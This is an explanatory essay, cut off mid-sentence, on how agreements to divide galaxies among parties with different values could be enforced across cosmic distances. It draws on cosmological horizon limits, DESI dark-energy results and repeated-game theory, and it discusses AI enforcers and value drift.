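# Enforcing and verifying agreements to divide the long-term future across cosmic time and distance

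## What an agreement to divide the future has to achieve

A value-sharing agreement is a deal in which parties with different values divide future resources, or promise to use some of them for each other's ends. The resources are the stars and galaxies that spacecraft from the Solar System could one day reach. A party can be a state, a political or religious group, or an AI system, and the term includes its successors. A settlement is a star system or galaxy that a party has populated or filled with industry.

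Nobody has ever made such an agreement, and nobody could carry one out today. The evidence on the subject is uneven. The firmest evidence comes from physics, since the speed of light and the expansion of the universe determine who can ever reach or signal to whom. Game theorists can work out what parties would do if they had certain aims and information, but not whether real parties would have them. Computer science has results on copying data without errors and on proving that a program meets its specification. Researchers can also test present AI systems for faults that would make an AI unfit to enforce an agreement, though today's systems may bear little resemblance to an AI that could do the job. Treaties and constitutions provide evidence from real agreements, but only from one planet and over a tiny fraction of the time at stake.

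### Why anyone would want one

The basic transaction is called moral trade. *Moral trade*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the example of Greg and Paul. Greg, who cares more about animals than about poverty, gives nothing to anti-poverty charities. Paul, who has the opposite priorities, eats meat. If Paul becomes vegetarian in exchange for Greg donating to anti-poverty charities, both think the world has improved, and neither has had to change his ethical views.

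Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, applies the idea to galaxies. Suppose most people want a future that common sense would recognise as good, while a small group holds that the best world is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the small group gets every other galaxy within reach, each side gets nearly everything it could have hoped for. The deal works because one galaxy is enough for the majority. If both sides want as many galaxies as they can get, for incompatible purposes, the gains would probably be small, according to the essay, unless the two sides find a use of matter that serves both, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

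Gains can also come from many owners contributing to something they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something that all of them value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a galaxy of her own simulations is worth 1 to its owner, and that a galaxy of the shared good is worth 0.001 to each of the million. An owner who switches alone gives up 1 and gets 0.001. If all of them switch, each gives up 1 and gets 1,000. An owner therefore has no selfish reason to switch alone, but does have one to sign a contract that binds them all.

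An agreement to divide the future has to outlast the people who sign it. Nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the Solar System, which *How to make the future better* gives as a reason to care about who gets them. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so an agreement that lapsed when its signatories died would expire before the first probe arrived there. The agreement would also have to hold long after arrival, since Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, puts the plausible lifespan of life in space at trillions of years.

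A mechanism that lets a party commit to a promise may also let it commit to a threat. *Convergence and Compromise* describes Alice, who does not care about animals and threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he would prefer that Alice had never appeared. An agreement worth signing therefore has to make promises binding without making extortion easier.

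### Why no central government could police it

On Earth, a state stands behind most contracts, and its courts and police act within days or years. Such enforcement gradually weakens with distance. A signal to Mars takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes one way, according to an essay in The Space Review on how delay affects law and command. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites an observation by Kevin Kohler that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia. Nobody knows how quickly government breaks down beyond that point, but it would be surprising if any of it survived a delay of two million years, which is eight million times as long.

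A capital in the Milky Way would learn of a conquest in Andromeda 2.5 million years after it happened, and a fleet sent the same day would take at least as long to get there. Civilizations in closer galaxies would have reason not to intervene, since punishing an aggressor uses resources that each would rather put into its own defences. The expansion of space will eventually carry still more distant settlements out of range of any message from the capital.

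### What could go wrong without common rules

The absence of a central police force would matter less if settlements could leave each other alone. Perhaps they mostly could if defending a star system takes far fewer resources than attacking one, because each could then govern itself without much fear of its neighbours. Several harms would still remain.

One outcome an agreement has to prevent is a wasteful race for unclaimed resources. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who hop from star to star, with each colony sending out the next generation of "seeds". Without enforceable property rights in empty systems, only those who spread at the highest sustainable speed stay near the frontier, so it ends up belonging to whoever will use the most resources to go faster. How much such a race would waste is disputed. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity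 Institute, points out that Hanson assumed short hops, and hence many generations over which selection could act, whereas probes that cross long distances in one go involve few generations and limited resources. It grants that competition might still push settlers towards strategies that use more resources. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small, very fast craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. If so, a first wave would need relatively little energy, and the waste would come from trying to beat a rival's wave by a small margin.

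A second harm is that one reckless settlement could endanger all the others. The usual example is vacuum decay, a speculative process in which an extreme experiment tips empty space into a more stable state, and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it meets. If each of N settlements independently has a probability p of triggering such a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a hundred billion settled star systems, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, this is almost 1. If physics rules the disaster out, p is zero for every settlement. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, puts the probability that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay on purpose at about 25%. This is one person's estimate on an open question in physics, but if the disaster did happen, punishing those responsible would be useless.

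An agreement also has to guard against suffering on a vast scale. A settlement with bad or careless values could create far more suffering than all of today's factory farms, and the same ease of defence that keeps the peace would keep rescuers out. This could happen without malice. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* lists ways in which space colonisation would probably multiply suffering even with humans still in charge, such as by spreading wild animals to new worlds.

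Phil Torres would add war to the list. He argues that catastrophic conflict between distant civilisations is likely enough that humanity should delay colonisation for as long as possible, a position set out in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), an essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, agrees that strategy should take the risk of suffering seriously. But he finds the picture of a war of all against all largely flawed, and fears that belief in it will keep people from colonising space. Much of this disagreement depends on the resources needed for attack relative to defence between stars, which nobody can yet measure. The case for common rules does not depend on Torres being right, since racing, shared disasters and suffering at home can all happen without war.

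### Two kinds of promise

Some clauses in a value-sharing agreement are promises to send nothing to a region, such as a galaxy assigned to the other party. An outsider can in principle check such a promise, because a settlement that uses a good part of a star's power has to give off waste heat. Other clauses are promises to do something inside one's own region for the other party's sake. These are much harder to check, because compliance depends on which computations the machines run, and machines running different computations look alike from far away.

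How hard a promise is to check depends on where the evidence is, and has little to do with whether it is a promise to act or to refrain. A promise never to torture anyone within one's own territory is a promise to refrain, but an outsider will find it as hard to check as any promise to act.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* gives an example of the harder kind. Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Andy values hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, and in return Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl.

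The essay does not explain why they would trade instead of each pursuing their own wishes at home, but there is a plausible motive. Suppose Earl wants copies of himself far from any disaster that might strike the Milky Way, so he values a unit of resources spent on copies in Andromeda at 3 and a unit spent at home at 1. Andy values hedonium at 1 per unit wherever it runs. If Earl runs two units of hedonium at home in exchange for Andy running one unit of Earl's copies in Andromeda, each gains 1.

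Now suppose Andy cheats by running hedonium on the machines he promised to Earl. His gain rises from 1 to 2, while Earl loses 2. From Earth, the computers look the same as they would if Andy were honest. Even if word gets out, it reaches Earl about two million years later, using the essay's round figure, and Earl has kept his side of the agreement all that time. He can then stop, but news of that takes another two million years to reach Andromeda. The response lag, which is the time from a breach until its consequences reach the party that committed it, is therefore about four million years. Andy's other trading partners may take even longer to learn that he cheated.

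A promise to keep out of a galaxy avoids the problem of disguise but not the problem of delay. The promise matters most while the galaxy is still empty. If galaxies are easy to defend, settlers can protect one they already hold, but whoever reaches an empty one first can take it, and a party that does so in breach of its promise may be impossible to remove.

### Three ways a promise can bind

Earl and Andy might keep their bargain because each continues to find it worthwhile. Earl runs hedonium this century because he expects Andy to run copies in later ones, and Andy reasons the same way. This requires only a way to notice a breach and a willingness to respond, and it is how sovereign states keep many of their treaties. But with a response lag of four million years, the parties would have to be very patient.

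They could instead accept an enforcer, a system (usually an AI) with the power and the task of making parties keep the agreement. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how two countries might build one. They would train an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do any task at least as well as a person) to understand their treaty and aim to enforce it. They would store copies of it in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that the working versions still had the same aim. Each side would also need proof that every military and police AI on the other side was loyal to the treaty. For Earl and Andy, the enforcer would have to be in Andromeda, within reach of Andy's computers. Forethought's nightwatchman proposal would put an enforcer on every departing probe for this reason.

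The remaining way is to build successors who want what the parties agreed to. Before anyone leaves, Earl and Andy could design the mind that will run Andromeda to care about hedonium and copies of Earl in the proportion they had settled on. It would then keep the bargain with nobody watching, because it would want to do what the bargain requires. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a similar possibility, in which several AI systems collaborate on a single successor agent that represents their combined goals.

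The last two ways overlap, because an enforcer is also a mind that somebody built to want the agreement kept. The practical difference is how many minds have to stay faithful to the agreement. With designed successors, everyone who holds power must stay faithful, whereas an enforcer can keep the agreement in force alone, whatever others in the settlement want, as long as they cannot overpower it.

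Both are exposed to value drift, an unintended change in what an agent or institution pursues. A computer can preserve a text without error for an extremely long time, but that does not rule out drift, because an agent that acts in the world has to keep learning. Forethought's lock-in paper observes that humans seem to hold their values as a tangle of habits and intuitions, with no separate record that experience leaves unchanged. If AI systems turn out the same way, learning could shift their aims even while every stored copy of the treaty stayed intact.

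If a binding method works, it produces lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-term future can hardly change. Under the lock-in paper's definition, a feature locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. *Persistent Path-Dependence* adopts this definition but notes that it has no precise boundary. One merit of the definition is that it covers rulers who could change course but never will.

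Lock-in alarms many people, and a permanent division of the galaxies is a concrete example of it. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which the distribution of wealth just before advanced AI becomes the basis for everlasting property rights over cosmic resources, with some people buying up other people's galaxies. But lock-in can also happen without an agreement. One example in the lock-in paper is independent groups sending colonisation waves in different directions until coordination among them becomes permanently impossible. If defending territory also takes few resources, whatever division the first arrivals make could last as long as any treaty.

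## Settling before departure what cannot be settled later

Two settlements can coordinate only while they can exchange messages. Settlements in different galaxy groups eventually lose contact, and the standard model of cosmology is precise enough to predict how many messages they can exchange before then. The parties have to agree before departure on anything those messages cannot settle.

### How far a signal can ever travel

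Space is expanding, so galaxies that gravity does not hold together move apart, and the farther apart two of them are, the faster the distance between them grows. Cosmologists describe this expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which gives the size of space at time t relative to its size today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when the distances between groups of galaxies have doubled. Dividing the distance between two galaxies at any time by the scale factor at that time gives their comoving distance, which stays nearly constant as space expands and equals the ordinary distance between them today.

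In a short time dt, light travels a distance c dt, where c is the speed of light. On the present-day map this is only c dt/a(t), so a signal crosses less of the map each year as space grows. Adding up all its future progress gives the farthest point it can ever reach:

D = c ∫ dt/a(t), from now to the infinite future.

If this sum grows without limit, light that leaves here today will eventually reach every galaxy. If it approaches a finite value (that is, if the integral converges), D is the distance to the event horizon, and nothing sent now will ever get past it. Ellis's *On horizons and the cosmic landscape* states that a universe that expands forever has such a horizon if and only if the integral converges. If the scale factor grows as a power of time, t^p, the integral converges when p is greater than 1, meaning the expansion keeps accelerating, and diverges otherwise. It also converges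 if the scale factor grows exponentially.

In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, the expansion of the universe accelerates because of dark energy, an unexplained form of energy whose density stays the same as space grows. Distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. On this model, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the event horizon at 16.5 billion light-years in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), and estimates that the region inside it, which he calls the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, and (16.5/46.4)³ is about 0.045, so more than 95% of the galaxies in the observable universe are already out of reach.

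The distance a ship can reach is proportional to its average speed. A ship that averages half the speed of light can get half as far as light can, so it can reach only an eighth as many galaxies. To maintain that average, it has to speed up again from time to time, because expansion slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes.

### How many exchanges are left

The figure of 16.5 billion light-years is also the total distance on the present-day map that light can cover from now on, whether it travels in a straight line or back and forth. This total limits how many exchanges two regions can still make. If they are a distance d apart on the map, each round trip uses 2d, so n round trips are possible only if n × 2d is at most 16.5 billion light-years.

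This count assumes that somebody is already there to answer, but a ship has to arrive first. While a ship at a tenth of light speed covers a distance d, light could cover 10d, which is five round trips over the same distance.

| Separation today | Round trips left, counting from now | Round trips left after a ship at a tenth of light speed arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million light-years (the Virgo cluster) | 165 | 160 |
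| 100 million light-years | 82 | 77 |
| 1 billion light-years | 8 | 3 |
| 8.25 billion light-years | 1 | ship never arrives |
| More than 8.25 billion light-years | 0 | ship never arrives |

The round trips also get longer. With Ord's values for the expansion, the first one between regions a billion light-years apart takes a little over two billion years. The eighth takes about 28 billion years and ends some 60 billion years from now. Signals arrive fainter and at longer wavelengths as space stretches, so exchanges may become impractical before they reach the theoretical limit. Both sides can work out which exchange will be their last, and knowing this may weaken their reasons to cooperate well before it happens.

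A reply can come back only from galaxies within 8.25 billion light-years, which is half the distance to the horizon. A sphere of half the radius holds an eighth of the volume, so roughly seven-eighths of the galaxies that light from here can reach lie beyond that limit. A party that sends settlers to one of them will never learn whether they arrived. The settlers could still talk to their neighbours. If they travelled 12 billion light-years at almost the speed of light, they would have time for about 225 round-trip exchanges of messages with a group 10 million light-years from their new home.

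Whether two parties can communicate depends on the distance between them, not on how far either is from Earth. Two settlements 9 billion light-years from Earth in opposite directions are 18 billion light-years apart, too far for any message ever to pass between them. Relay stations would not help, because a relayed message still has to cross the whole distance.

None of this applies within a bound group, a set of galaxies that gravity holds together. Expansion does not pull these galaxies apart, so it doesn't limit how many times they can exchange messages. The Milky Way and Andromeda belong to the same bound group, the Local Group, which has 55 galaxies. Earl and Andy, the trading partners on Earth and in Andromeda, have to wait about five million years for each reply, but they can keep exchanging messages indefinitely. Ord expects the two galaxies to have merged by the time the Local Group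 has lost contact with every other group, about 150 billion years from now.

### Sorting the clauses

Negotiators could use these figures to check a draft agreement clause by clause. For each clause, they would ask how many exchanges of messages it would take to settle the matter, whether the regions concerned can still complete that many, and whether the matter can wait that long.

Some matters can wait until after departure. Earl and Andy might review every hundred million years how much hedonium one copy of Earl is worth, since keeping an outdated rate for a few million years would do no great harm. The agreement would still need an interim rule that applies until an answer arrives, even if none ever does. Regions a billion light-years apart have much less opportunity for such reviews. If their diplomats needed eight drafts to agree on a new rate, they would use up all the contact the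 two regions will ever have.

Whether a clause should be settled before departure therefore depends on how far apart the parties will be. Inside the Local Group, they can review the exchange rate later by message. Regions 5 billion light-years apart have time for only one round trip of messages, so the parties would do better to fix the rate, or a formula that each side can apply alone, before departure.

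Other matters need a local decision-maker, because the answer has to come quickly or nobody can foresee the question. Suppose physicists in a distant settlement plan an experiment that might set off vacuum decay. A ruling from another galaxy would arrive millions of years late. Or suppose the agreement bans torture, and the settlement builds a kind of mind that nobody imagined when the parties wrote the ban. Someone there has to decide whether the ban protects it. The parties can leave such decisions until later, but before departure they have to agree who will make them and within what limits.

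The allocation of territory is one of the terms that must be complete at launch. If galaxies are easy to defend, a dispute over an empty one will be over before the first message about it arrives. The allocation should use the present-day map, either by naming galaxies or by drawing boundaries in comoving distance. If a boundary were set at a fixed ordinary distance from Earth, the expansion of space would carry galaxies past it, and a party could lose territory without anyone having moved.

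The allocation also determines how well the parties can deal with each other later. If each takes half of the sky, most of their galaxies will eventually have no contact with the other side. If each takes some galaxies in every bound group, they stay in contact everywhere, but each has a potential enemy nearby for as long as both survive. Splitting the sky suits an agreement in which the parties promise only to keep out of each other's territory. Promises to do things for one another, such as running copies of Earl, are easier to supervise when the parties share each group.

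The launch text should also specify the enforcer's design and who may amend the agreement. Once a settlement has left, a correction to its enforcer can reach it only as a message, which the settlement may by then be able to ignore. A message that claims to amend the treaty is also useless unless its recipients already know who has the authority to amend it. Ord makes the more general point that a civilisation would have to set its outposts off in a good direction before they become isolated.

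Forethought's lock-in paper adds a way to settle disputes between regions that lose contact and later meet again. In its example, two branches of a single institution have kept the original values but developed different procedures for acting on them. If each also holds a perfect copy of an algorithm specified in advance for settling such differences, they can run it and accept the result. The algorithm could be useful to settlers who reach the same galaxy by different routes, or to distant parts of the Local Group as its galaxies merge. Regions that cosmic expansion has separated for good will never need it.

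Rivals would find this harder than two branches with the same values. An algorithm works from facts, and each side would have a reason to submit false ones, for instance about who arrived first. The parties could limit the problem by choosing facts that nobody can fake. For example, a rule might give a disputed galaxy to whichever party's assigned territory lies closest to it on the present-day map, with a fixed order of priority for ties. Both sides could work out the answer without trusting each other's records. But the rule would not make the losing side leave, so it would need backing from an enforcer or from the losing side's own interest in keeping the peace.

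### What it costs to wait

Terms that have to last for billions of years deserve careful thought, and the expansion of the universe leaves plenty of time for it. The horizon moves inward by about one light-year a year on the present-day map. Ord estimates that this shrinks the affectable universe by roughly one part in 5 billion annually, so 10,000 years of deliberation would lose about two millionths of it. The absolute loss is large, about three galaxies a year or 30,000 in all, but Ord argues that the proportion matters more for most purposes. By his figures, a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies, but a billion years would lose about 20%.

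If 10,000 years of further work raised the chance of a successful agreement from 50% to 51%, expected value would rise by 2%, which is 10,000 times the loss from expansion. This assumes that the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies and that it does not matter when the value arrives. Someone who thinks a good world is worth less the later it comes would count the delay itself as a loss.

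The starlight lost while settlers wait hardly matters if they can get energy by a method such as dropping matter into black holes, as Ord suggests they might. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their whole lives, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light on the way in.

Delaying departure risks a larger loss from catastrophe than from cosmic expansion. Forethought's lock-in paper cites an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the risk that a natural disaster wipes out humanity or permanently ruins civilisation this century. At that rate, the risk over 10,000 years would be about 1%, or 5,000 times the loss from expansion. According to the paper, a civilisation that runs on AI should survive such disasters easily, with copies of everything important in many places and energy sources that do not depend on sunlight. If so, it would be sensible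 to reach that level of safety first and deliberate afterwards. Wars and accidents with new technology could add far more risk than asteroids do, but nobody has a reliable figure for them over such a period.

A rival might also leave first. If two fleets travel at the same speed, the one that departs a year earlier reaches every galaxy on the route a year earlier, and it can keep them all if defence is easy. A party that deliberates for 10,000 years loses two millionths of the affectable universe to cosmic expansion, but it could lose nearly everything to a rival that deliberated for one year less.

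The parties could deal with this by first agreeing that nobody launches until the full terms are ready. This ban would be much easier to enforce than the final agreement because everyone would still be in the Solar System, where signals take minutes or hours. Forethought's lock-in paper argues that a single dominant institution could keep others from leaving without permission, and might need to, because anyone who escaped could build up a civilisation strong enough to threaten it. Without such an institution, rival powers would have to watch each other. A launch towards every reachable galaxy would be hard to hide if it used minutes of the Sun's entire energy output. Inspectors would be most likely to miss the launch of a single small probe that could build more probes at its destination, since it would need far less energy.

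A party that does not trust the ban could instead launch immediately and negotiate afterward, because signals travel faster than ships. A ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light to a galaxy a billion light-years away would arrive about 10 million years after a light signal that left at the same time. The parties could therefore negotiate for millions of years after launch and still send terms that reach the galaxy before the ship does. For Andromeda, the margin is about 25,000 years.

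This would reduce the need to settle the allocation clauses before departure, but the enforcer and the authority to amend would still have to be settled by then. The ship would have to carry a system that follows the later message, does not act without one, and can tell a genuine message from a forgery. Any group that seized the transmitter on Earth would also have a chance to rewrite the terms for everyone.

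### If dark energy is weakening

The counts of remaining exchanges assume that the density of dark energy stays constant, but recent measurements cast some doubt on this. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If the density is constant, w = −1. To test whether w changes over time, they often fit the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the scale of the universe relative to today, w₀ is today's value of w, and wₐ measures how much w has changed.

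The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to measure how fast space expanded at different times. Galaxies are slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, a pattern left over from the early universe, and DESI uses that distance as a standard ruler. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars from the first three years of observations. When combined with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow, the data fit dark energy that changes over time better than dark energy with a constant density, at 3.1 sigma. Chance produces a deviation of 3 sigma or more about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually ask for 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

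Adding data on exploding stars, which provide a separate measure of distance, gave 2.8 sigma with the Pantheon+ catalogue, 3.8 with Union3 and 4.2 with the Dark Energy Survey's, as *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports. The best fits had w₀ above −1 and wₐ below 0, which means dark energy is now weakening.

Later work has brought the catalogues closer together. Recalibrating the Dark Energy Survey's exploding stars lowered their figure from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma, according to *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), while reanalyses put Pantheon+ at 3.2 and an updated Union3 at 3.4. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which used newer South Pole Telescope data on the afterglow, found less than 3 sigma for two of the three catalogues. In *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances*, Kolonia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether misjudged errors, including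 overlaps between the catalogues, could explain the signal. They concluded that errors of the kind they considered could not.

Another doubt concerns how much of the afterglow electrons scattered on its way to us. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) argues that if they scattered more than cosmologists usually assume, the afterglow and DESI together provide no evidence that dark energy is changing, and adding exploding stars gives evidence of less than 2 sigma. It also cites a study that tried a similar adjustment and concluded that it does not remove the preference for changing dark energy.

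Experts disagree sharply about whether dark energy is fading. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by DESI's result. George Efstathiou, a cosmologist at Cambridge, told Schilling he was more confident that DESI's interpretation is wrong than the DESI team is that its result is not a fluke. The signal is worth taking seriously because it has survived more than a year of checks, but it has not grown stronger in that time and should not be relied on.

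Even if dark energy weakens considerably, the event horizon may remain, though farther away. If dark energy dominates and w settles at a constant value above −1, the scale factor a grows as t^p, with p = 2/(3(1 + w)). A horizon exists if the integral of dt/a to infinite time converges, which it does when p is greater than 1, and so whenever w is below −1/3. *The Expanding Universe* (Davis 2026) states a stricter condition, that the expansion must approach at least an exponential rate, but power-law growth with p greater than 1 is enough.

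The horizon would disappear if dark energy faded enough for the expansion to stop accelerating for good. The formula cosmologists fit to the data predicts this when wₐ is negative, because the density of dark energy then falls towards zero as space grows. But it also makes w rise forever, and nobody has good reason to trust it billions of years beyond the observations it was fitted to.

In a universe that expanded forever without a horizon, no exchange would have to be the last, but the waits would still get longer. If ordinary matter came to control the expansion, the map distance that light had covered since the Big Bang would grow only as the cube root of time, so it would double only once the universe was eight times as old. The number of reachable galaxies would have no limit, so the parties could not divide them by list and would need a rule that covered galaxies nobody had yet seen.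 Ord adds that settlers in such a universe would eventually meet other civilisations, which would not be parties to the agreement.

Other possibilities are worse for the parties. If fading dark energy let gravity pull the universe back together, both time and the number of exchanges would be limited, even within bound groups. If w were instead below −1, expansion would eventually tear those groups apart.

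The parties can write their terms before knowing which of these is right by tying clauses to measurements instead of dates. For example, a provision to switch off enforcers after isolation could take effect only when contact has become impossible. The first few exchanges also matter more than the distant ones and depend less on how dark energy behaves in the far future. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report, reports that DESI's full five-year analysis, with more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, is expected in 2027. If that analysis doesn't settle the question, waiting another century to observe would lose about one part in 50 million of the affectable universe.

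## Testing whether the agreement can hold without an enforcer

An agreement needs no enforcer if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, given how the others would respond to a breach. Game theorists call such an agreement self-enforcing and have spent decades working out when one is possible. Their results apply at any distance, provided the calculation includes the delay before the others can respond. But these results assume parties with specified aims and information, and real settlements may not meet those assumptions.

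### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Earl and Andy each choose every year whether to honour their trade or cheat. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both honour it and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single year, cheating gives a higher payoff whatever the other does (3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0). Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would prefer 2.

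Repetition helps because each party can base its later conduct on what the other has done. The simplest such plan, grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other party cheats and then cheat forever. A party that cheats against this plan gains 1 until the response arrives and loses 1 a year from then on, so it will keep the agreement if it cares enough about the later years.

The folk theorem generalises this result. If the players are patient enough and can see each other's moves, almost any division of payoffs can be an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them to. (In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone.) In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) proved a version in which players punish by returning to the one-year outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in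 Repeated Games*, extended it to harsher punishments that players would still be willing to carry out.

The theorem allows many outcomes besides fair deals. Suppose both honour the trade 60% of the time, and only Earl honours it the other 40%. Earl then averages 1.2 a year and Andy 2.4, and if both are patient enough, neither gains by departing from this pattern. Permanent mutual cheating is also an equilibrium. So the theorem shows that an agreement could hold, but not that the parties would reach it.

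### How long a lag patience can bear

Let c be a party's yearly payoff from cooperating, d its payoff from cheating a partner who still cooperates, and p its payoff once punishment begins. Let L be the response lag in years. The discount rate r combines impatience with the yearly chance that the relationship ends, for instance because one party does not survive. A payoff t years away is therefore weighted by exp(−rt).

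Cooperating forever is worth c/r. A cheat gets d for L years and p after that, which is worth [d(1 − exp(−rL)) + p exp(−rL)]/r. Cooperation is at least as good if

exp(−rL) ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

With d = 3, c = 2 and p = 1, the right-hand side is 1/2, so rL can be at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Parties | Response lag | Highest r at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Stars 10 light-years apart | 20 years | 3.5% a year |
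| Opposite sides of the Milky Way | about 200,000 years | 3.5 in a million a year |
| Earl and Andy | 5 million years | 1.4 in ten million a year |
| The Milky Way and the Virgo cluster | about 100 million years | 7 in a billion a year |

People who discount the future at 1% a year could sustain such a trade with stars up to about 35 light-years away. Earl and Andy would need to be tens of thousands of times more patient. The distance limit doubles if Andy cares whether hedonium exists rather than whether he has heard about it, because his loss then begins when Earl stops running it, after 2.5 million years.

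Under the formula, a lag of five million years would seem short to a party with no impatience and almost no risk of disappearing, because that party would expect to lose the benefits of trade for far longer if it cheated. An AI built to value all times equally might fit this description. The formula therefore does not support Forethought's claim that any system that relies on seeing and punishing wrongdoing across millions of light-years is bound to fail.

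Patience matters more than the terms of the trade, because the highest tolerable value of rL is the logarithm of (d − p)/(d − c). With d − p fixed at 2, cutting the temptation to cheat, d − c, a thousandfold from 1 to 0.001 would raise the limit only about elevenfold, from 0.69 to 7.6. Making r eleven times smaller would have the same effect.

Even a perfectly patient party has to allow for hazards that could end the relationship. For such a party, exp(−rL) is the probability that the relationship will still exist when the response arrives, and with these payoffs it must be at least a half. If Earl and Andy face equal and independent risks, each has to last about 14 million years on average, and no human institution has lasted a thousandth of that. The estimate of natural catastrophe cited earlier, 1 in 10,000 a century, is one in a million a year, which is seven times the highest rate at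 which the trade still works. A civilisation with copies of everything important in many places might last far longer. But value drift is also a hazard. If Andy's successors stop caring about hedonium, Earl loses his means of punishing them even if they survive.

Cosmic expansion adds to the problem by lengthening the lag, so an agreement that passes the test today can fail it later even if neither party changes. For regions a billion light-years apart, the eighth round trip takes about thirteen times as long as the first, so the highest tolerable r is about thirteen times lower.

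Patience gives no protection at all against some gains that a party can seize once and keep. Suppose Andy breaks a promise to leave an empty galaxy alone, and it yields him g a year forever. Once the news has gone round, he loses c − p a year from the broken trade. He keeps his promise only if

exp(−rL)(c − p) ≥ g.

The exponential can never be greater than 1, so if the galaxy is worth more to him than the trade, he takes it however patient he is. In ordinary cheating, the gain ends when the punishment begins, but he keeps an easily defended galaxy after the trade has ended. The parties could build up so much trade that it is worth more than any single galaxy, but a party would lose the same trade whether it seized one galaxy or a thousand at once.

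### When both sides know which exchange is the last

Two regions a billion light-years apart have eight round-trip exchanges left, and both can work this out. At the eighth, neither has to fear a later response, so both cheat. At the seventh, each expects the other to cheat next time whatever happens now, so neither has anything to lose by cheating, and both do. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier exchange, so the two regions never begin to cooperate.

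The parties may also go on existing long after they lose contact. If one of them has promised to run copies of Earl after the final message, fear of punishment gives it no reason to keep that promise.

Backward induction requires the parties to know which exchange will be the last. If the cosmologists on both sides thought there was always a good chance of another exchange, the game would resemble an endless one. Current uncertainty about dark energy leaves some room for this, but better measurements could remove it.

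Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that one side's slight doubt about the other's character can also be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose Earl thinks Andy may be committed to tit for tat, which means copying the partner's last move. Even a purely selfish Andy then has reason to play that way until near the end, because revealing his selfishness would end the cooperation. This works best in long games, and eight exchanges may be too few.

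Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that cooperation can survive a known ending even among players who have no such doubts. Each player must do better in one equilibrium of the single game than in another, and the game must be repeated enough times. With three or more players, the possible payoffs must also vary enough that the group can punish one member without punishing everyone. The players then reward good conduct by choosing the better equilibrium in the final rounds and punish a breach by choosing the worse one. The prisoner's dilemma fails the first condition because its only equilibrium is mutual cheating.

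Suppose the two regions also decide at each exchange whether to keep open a resource-intensive channel for sharing discoveries. If both keep it open, each gets 4. If both close it, each gets 1. If only one keeps it open, that region gets 0 and the other gets 1. Both open and both closed are equilibria, since neither side gains by switching alone. With two exchanges left, the regions can agree to honour their trade in the first and to keep the channel open in the second only if both honoured it. A region that cheats then gains 1 in the first exchange but loses 3 in the second. Trade survives until the last exchange, when it still breaks down.

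To use this method, separated regions would need some joint activity that still mattered at their final exchange. Closing the channel would also hurt the injured party, which might prefer to forgive, so the threat works only if the punishment is renegotiation-proof, meaning that the parties would not both prefer to drop it.

### What people do in repeated games

Economists have tested parts of this theory by paying volunteers to play the prisoner's dilemma on computers. An experiment cannot last forever, so after each round a random draw decides whether the game continues. A 3/4 chance of continuing gives the next round three-quarters of the weight of the present one, so this probability serves as exp(−rL).

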